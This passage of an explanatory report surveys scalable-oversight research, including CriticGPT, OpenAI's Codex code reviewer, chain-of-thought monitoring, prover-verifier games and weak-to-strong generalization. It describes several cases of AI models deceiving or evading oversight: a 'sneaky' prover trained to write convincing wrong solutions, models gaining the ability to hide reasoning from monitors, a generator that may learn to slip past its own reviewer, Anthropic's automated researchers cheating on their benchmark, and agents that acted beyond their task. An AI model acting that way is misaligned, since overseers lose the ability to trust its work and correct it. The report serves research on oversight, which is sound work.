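The researchers also returned to the gap between what a model can detect and what it can put into words. They trained models to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time. Critics could therefore find bugs that a model's yes-or-no judgment missed. The researchers left the gap for later work.

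McAleese and colleagues called their work the first demonstration that a simple method of scalable oversight helps people spot problems more comprehensively in real RLHF data. The comparisons on natural bugs support that claim as worded. They don't show that the help leads to a better model, because nobody compared a model trained on labels from assisted people with one trained on labels from unassisted people. The researchers assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but warned that critics might also introduce consistent new biases. Their programs were short, typically 300 to 400 tokens, and a comment could point to the location of each bug. In a *Wired* quote republished by MIT News, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, said that CriticGPT might be "a stepping stone" toward more effective feedback in the long run.

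### A reviewer for working programmers

In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was starting to bring models like CriticGPT into its labeling. The successor it described in most detail, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), instead comments automatically on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. It is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Maja Trębacz had designed CriticGPT's search, but she and her colleagues wrote that CriticGPT was made for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use.

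Most earlier tools received only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. The new reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, which helps it find conflicts between a change and the rest of the program. When the researchers gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved the results further.

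OpenAI also took a position on the trade-off that McAleese and colleagues had left open. It put precision (the share of comments that are correct) ahead of recall (the share of real bugs that the reviewer reports), because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The expected value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

For illustration, suppose a programmer needs 10 minutes to check a comment and loses another 15 if it is wrong.

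| Comment | Chance it is correct | Minutes saved if correct | Expected gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 80% | 60 | 35 |
| Doubtful bug | 20% | 60 | −10 |
| Almost certain typo | 95% | 5 | −6 |
| Doubtful but very costly bug | 20% | 600 | 98 |

The last comment is probably wrong but still worth making, unlike the one about the typo, which is almost certainly right. A reviewer that stays silent whenever it is unsure would therefore miss some of the bugs that matter most, including any that a model had planted. Trębacz and colleagues let programmers adjust the balance with written instructions for each repository.

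OpenAI's researchers thought that a model for checking code during training, unlike a deployed reviewer, should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. They warned against using one model for both jobs, because a code generator trained to get its approval might pick up habits that made the model's later reviews worse.

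By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and it also checked every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests by people. These figures are a sign that programmers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

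They are also an uncertain measure of whether a comment is right. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code that wasn't theirs. Several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour's work that it was correct. She had also begun to see people rely on the reviewer as proof that code was safe.

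### When the same model writes and reviews

Codex uses the same model to write code and to review it. If the model is wrong about how a library works when it writes a program, it may make the same mistake during the review. It might also learn in training to write code that its own reviewer tends to approve. A better model doesn't automatically solve these problems, because the code generator improves along with the reviewer.

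In one experiment, OpenAI tested how many known bugs its newer reviewer could find with less computing power. An earlier reviewer had found these bugs, and people had confirmed them. The newer reviewer still found a large share with little computing power, which suggests that checking code can take much less of it than writing code. But as computing power was reduced, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people, which gives some reason for concern. The test also left out any bug that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed, and those are the bugs that a shared blind spot would produce.

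Trębacz and colleagues acknowledged that they had no clean way to measure whether the model was learning to avoid its own checks. Instead, they compared how often the reviewer raised useful issues in code written by Codex and in code written by people. They found it similarly effective on both and concluded that oversight was not being meaningfully weakened. But comment rates alone can't show this, because the reviewer would make fewer comments whether Codex had improved its code or become better at hiding bugs. They had also seen fewer pull requests that needed a bug fix later, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the reviewer's comments.

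A later experiment suggests that some models can improve their own code by reviewing it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solve 116 programming problems, then had each model review and correct both sets of solutions without running the code.

| Who wrote the program | Passed without review | Passed after GPT-5.5's review | Passed after Claude's review |
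|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own failed programs and broke six that had worked. Claude fixed three of its own and broke three. GPT-5.5 fixed only three of Claude's programs and broke 13 that had worked, so a different model was not always a better reviewer. Claude improved GPT-5.5's programs most, but it was the stronger programmer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of an independent reviewer from that of a more capable one.

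AI products sometimes review their own code on GitHub. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified about 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. In 208,145 cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. Codex's AI-reviewed pull requests were split almost evenly between those reviewed by Codex and those reviewed by other products. These counts are minimums, and people may also have reviewed the same code.

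### OpenAI's position in 2026

In the experiments on summaries and CriticGPT, critics advised a person who made the final judgment. By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that AI usually does the evaluating in one of the two main methods of alignment training, which rewards a model when its actions fit a specification or a set of preferences. He called the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers. He wrote that in an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the agents had held back from manipulating people but had taken other actions that went beyond their task.

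He thought being able to check whether alignment training has worked was arguably even more important than the training itself. OpenAI's main bet for checking this has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries to reward only the results of this reasoning, not its content, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

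Pachocki said that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and colleagues, traced the last two changes to how models are built and trained. Models that were better at predicting text could solve more problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give them more control over what they wrote. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers concluded that monitoring would become harder as models grew more intelligent.

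## Small models standing in for people: prover-verifier games and weak-to-strong generalization

OpenAI tested its critics on summaries and short programs, which people can already judge fairly well without help. No AI much smarter than people existed to experiment on, so in two further experiments the superalignment team had a small language model take the human's place and supervise a much larger one. Researchers can choose the gap in ability between the two models, and they can check whether the supervision worked by using problems with known answers.

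In the prover-verifier experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a strong model to write solutions that a weak model could check. In the weak-to-strong experiment, they trained a strong model on a weak model's flawed labels and measured how much the strong model outperformed the weak one.

### Correct answers that people could not follow

A solution is highly legible if a person or a weaker model can easily check whether it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first showed that ordinary training can make solutions less legible. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for reaching the right answers to grade-school math problems. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several different ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

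The researchers then gave 75 labelers a mix of correct and incorrect solutions, with 45 seconds to judge each one. The labelers reliably judged solutions written before the training but were slower and less accurate on later ones. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

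Most adults could solve such problems themselves with enough time. These labelers were weak judges because of the time limit, so the result may not carry over to people who have plenty of time but face a problem beyond their ability.

### The game, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues set up a game to keep solutions legible. A prover writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The prover plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its instructions. Each round has three steps.

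1. The researchers train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher. In the first round, all of these solutions come from the prover as it was before the game.
2. They train the prover with reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.
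3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with fresh copies of both models.

Each new verifier trains on the tricks that fooled the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. The sneaky prover automates what labelers did by hand when they inserted bugs for CriticGPT.

The prover's reward for a solution depends on how that solution's score compares with the average for its other solutions to the same problem.

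| Verifier's score | Answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Wrong | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | Correct | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.0 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −1.0 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Any solution with a below-average score earns −1, so the helpful prover loses reward for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier. A reward that always put correctness first worked less well. The researchers suspected that it led the two roles to quickly develop different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the math.

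In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, did everything else correctly, and got 75.

The game is meant to produce a prover and verifier with two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always finds a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealized version of the game, both properties hold exactly when neither side can gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, and it does not guarantee that training will reach such a state, so the researchers tested how close real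 models came.

### What the game achieved and what it cost

In tests, new sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power.

The helpful prover's accuracy also rose, and labelers judged its later solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it solved many more problems than before training, and its solutions were as easy to check as the original ones but no easier.

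OpenAI reported that training with the game improved accuracy only half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the model trained with the game and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax, but thought their experiment might exaggerate it because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem and a second turn its work into a readable proof.

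Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. Their solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after a "translator" rewrote its solutions. A single prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. The translated solutions were shorter and better organized, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily. They noted that their ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of its poor result.

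Using two models also spares developers from having to train the solver's reasoning to look convincing. Kirchner and colleagues warned that such training might teach a model to hide its intentions, a risk OpenAI was still trying to avoid in 2026.

### Where the game broke down

The game worked only when the verifier was neither too weak nor too strong. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One such prover, asked for the age of Shawna's father, concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round. The researchers suspected that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but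 they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

These failures matter for the comparison with people because nobody knows where a person would fall on this scale. A game that works with a verifier a thousand times smaller than the prover may not work with a human judge.

The game also requires knowing which answers are correct, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks where people often don't know. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write legible solutions to problems without them. They used only one set of math problems and did not test this.

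"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" presents weaker evidence on deception than on helpful solutions. It reports that people, like the verifiers, found errors in later sneaky solutions harder to spot. This finding came from a pilot study in which ten labelers judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. The researchers called the pilot potentially flawed. The main study did not include sneaky solutions, so it didn't test whether people would catch a prover that was trying to fool them.

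### Learning more than the supervisor knows

A legible solution helps the judge label it correctly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues instead assumed that many labels would be wrong and studied how much a strong model could still learn from them.

They first trained a small model on ground truth to serve as the weak supervisor. It labeled new examples, and a large model, the student, learned from those labels. The researchers also trained a copy of the large model on ground truth, and its score served as the ceiling. They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

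PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also copy the supervisor's errors and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher PGR because a large model learns a great deal during pretraining, its initial training on huge amounts of text. The labels may then only need to indicate which task to do. The researchers tested this idea in three settings.

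| Task | PGR with plain training | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About 0.5 when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 | Confidence loss, up to nearly 0.8 |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | A chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without labels, adding 0.1 to 0.2 |

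The confidence loss lets the student trust its own judgment when it disagrees with its supervisor. For each question, let f be the student's probability of "yes", w the supervisor's, and f̂ the student's own answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Training reduces

(1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly a prediction fits a target, and α is the weight on the student's own answer. This is the same as training the student toward a blended target of (1 − α)w + αf̂.

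Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training would pull the student down toward 0.3. Burns and colleagues used an α of 0.75 for the largest students, which makes the target 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. They raised α gradually from zero so that the student learned from the supervisor first.

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It slightly reduced smaller students' performance, and the rounding relied on knowing that about half the correct answers were "yes". None of the researchers' methods worked in every setting.

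In chess, students with very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without training on the puzzles. Results improved when the small model trained a slightly larger one, which then trained a still larger one. This step-by-step approach resembles the superalignment plan, but it brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in predicting preferences.

The preference task, which amounts to training a reward model, had the weakest results and is the most relevant to RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to models much smarter than people. They did not train a chatbot with the resulting reward models. Doing so might have produced even worse results, because the chatbot could have been rewarded for exploiting the reward models' errors.

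Burns, Leike and colleagues were still encouraged that student models almost always beat their supervisors. In OpenAI's announcement, they launched a $10 million grants program for research on aligning superhuman AI.

### Why people may be harder to learn from

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two differences between their experiment and the problem it stands for. Both could make the results look too good.

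First, human errors may be easier to imitate than small models' errors. A model trained on human writing should be very good at predicting what people would say, mistakes included. The students had no comparable practice in imitating small models, and larger students copied their supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell to 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss. In another experiment, they replaced a supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, and the student did much better. How well a student does therefore depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes as well as the number, and human mistakes are rarely random.

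Second, the pretraining text already contained answers written by people. GPT-4 had probably seen science questions much like those in the test, so a weak supervisor only had to bring out what GPT-4 had learned from human examples. No such examples will exist for work beyond human ability. The researchers did have some reassuring evidence on this point. When they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two newer image models that had learned from pictures without labels, the students still recovered 58% and 42% of the gap.

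### Better labels, and more from each label

Weak-to-strong generalization complements AI-assisted evaluation. Critics and legible solutions are supposed to make people's labels more accurate, while better generalization helps a model learn more from the labels people can give. The 2023 superalignment plan relied on both. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike gave the example of training a model to tell the truth on questions people can answer, so that it would also tell the truth on questions they can't.

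Suppose a critic raises label accuracy from 60% to 70%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student's accuracy would then be as follows.

| PGR | With 60% accurate labels | With 70% accurate labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 86% |

Each improvement helps on its own, and the two together help most. The calculation assumes that better labels don't change the PGR. The PGR rose with stronger supervisors on the language tasks, but it could fall if critics led people to make consistent mistakes that a student could easily learn.

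### Theory and automated research

Later theory helps explain why this kind of learning is fragile. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that

weak error − C√D ≤ student error ≤ weak error + C√D,

where D measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's, and C is a constant. The student can beat its supervisor by a wide margin only if D is large, but training on the supervisor's labels makes D smaller. Too much training can therefore remove the benefit. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, made the same point in plainer terms, writing that the method depends on the student not becoming too good at predicting the labels.

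Under stronger assumptions, disagreement between the student and the supervisor guarantees an improvement. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, compares several such results to the Pythagorean theorem. Yao and colleagues proved a version in which the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

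Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing their findings. Two human researchers had spent seven days on methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small public models. After five more days and about $18,000 in computing costs, the agents reached 0.97.

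The agents' methods transferred only in part. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, tasks the agents had not used to develop it. The second best reached 0.75 on math but made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautioned that this was an early trial of a single idea, but also said that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

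Some agents also tried to cheat. One ignored the weak supervisor and told the student to choose the most common answer to each math problem. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The agents could submit each idea to a server that returned its PGR, which can't be calculated without the correct answers. Nobody would have those answers in the situation the experiment is meant to represent.

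In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded from the experiment that automating this kind of research was already practical. Two of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had worked on both of OpenAI's experiments with small supervisors.

### Weak critics as teachers

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines weak supervision with critiques. The weak model comments on a strong model's answer rather than labeling it. It might point out a missing condition, for example, and the strong model then revises its answer. The researchers then train the strong model to answer without a comment as it would with one.

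On IFEval, a test of following instructions, this training raised the strong model's average score from 61.6% to 68.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. That test had only 121 questions, so the gain is uncertain.

An experiment without training suggests that the content of the comments only partly explains the improvement. The strong model made 16 attempts at each IFEval task, and at least one succeeded on 77.8% of tasks without comments. This rose to 90.8% when the weak model commented on each attempt, and to 88.5% when the researchers picked one of those comments at random and reused it for all 16. Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that good advice carries over from one answer to another. But they did not test revision without any comment, so some of the gain may have come from having a second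 try, as it may have with Saunders and colleagues' summaries.

Misleading comments can also do harm. On the science questions, the model did slightly worse after 16 attempts with comments chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one than with no comments. Jin and colleagues therefore trained only on comments that were relevant and led to a correct revised answer. They needed the correct answers to apply this filter, so the weak critic was not the only source of supervision.
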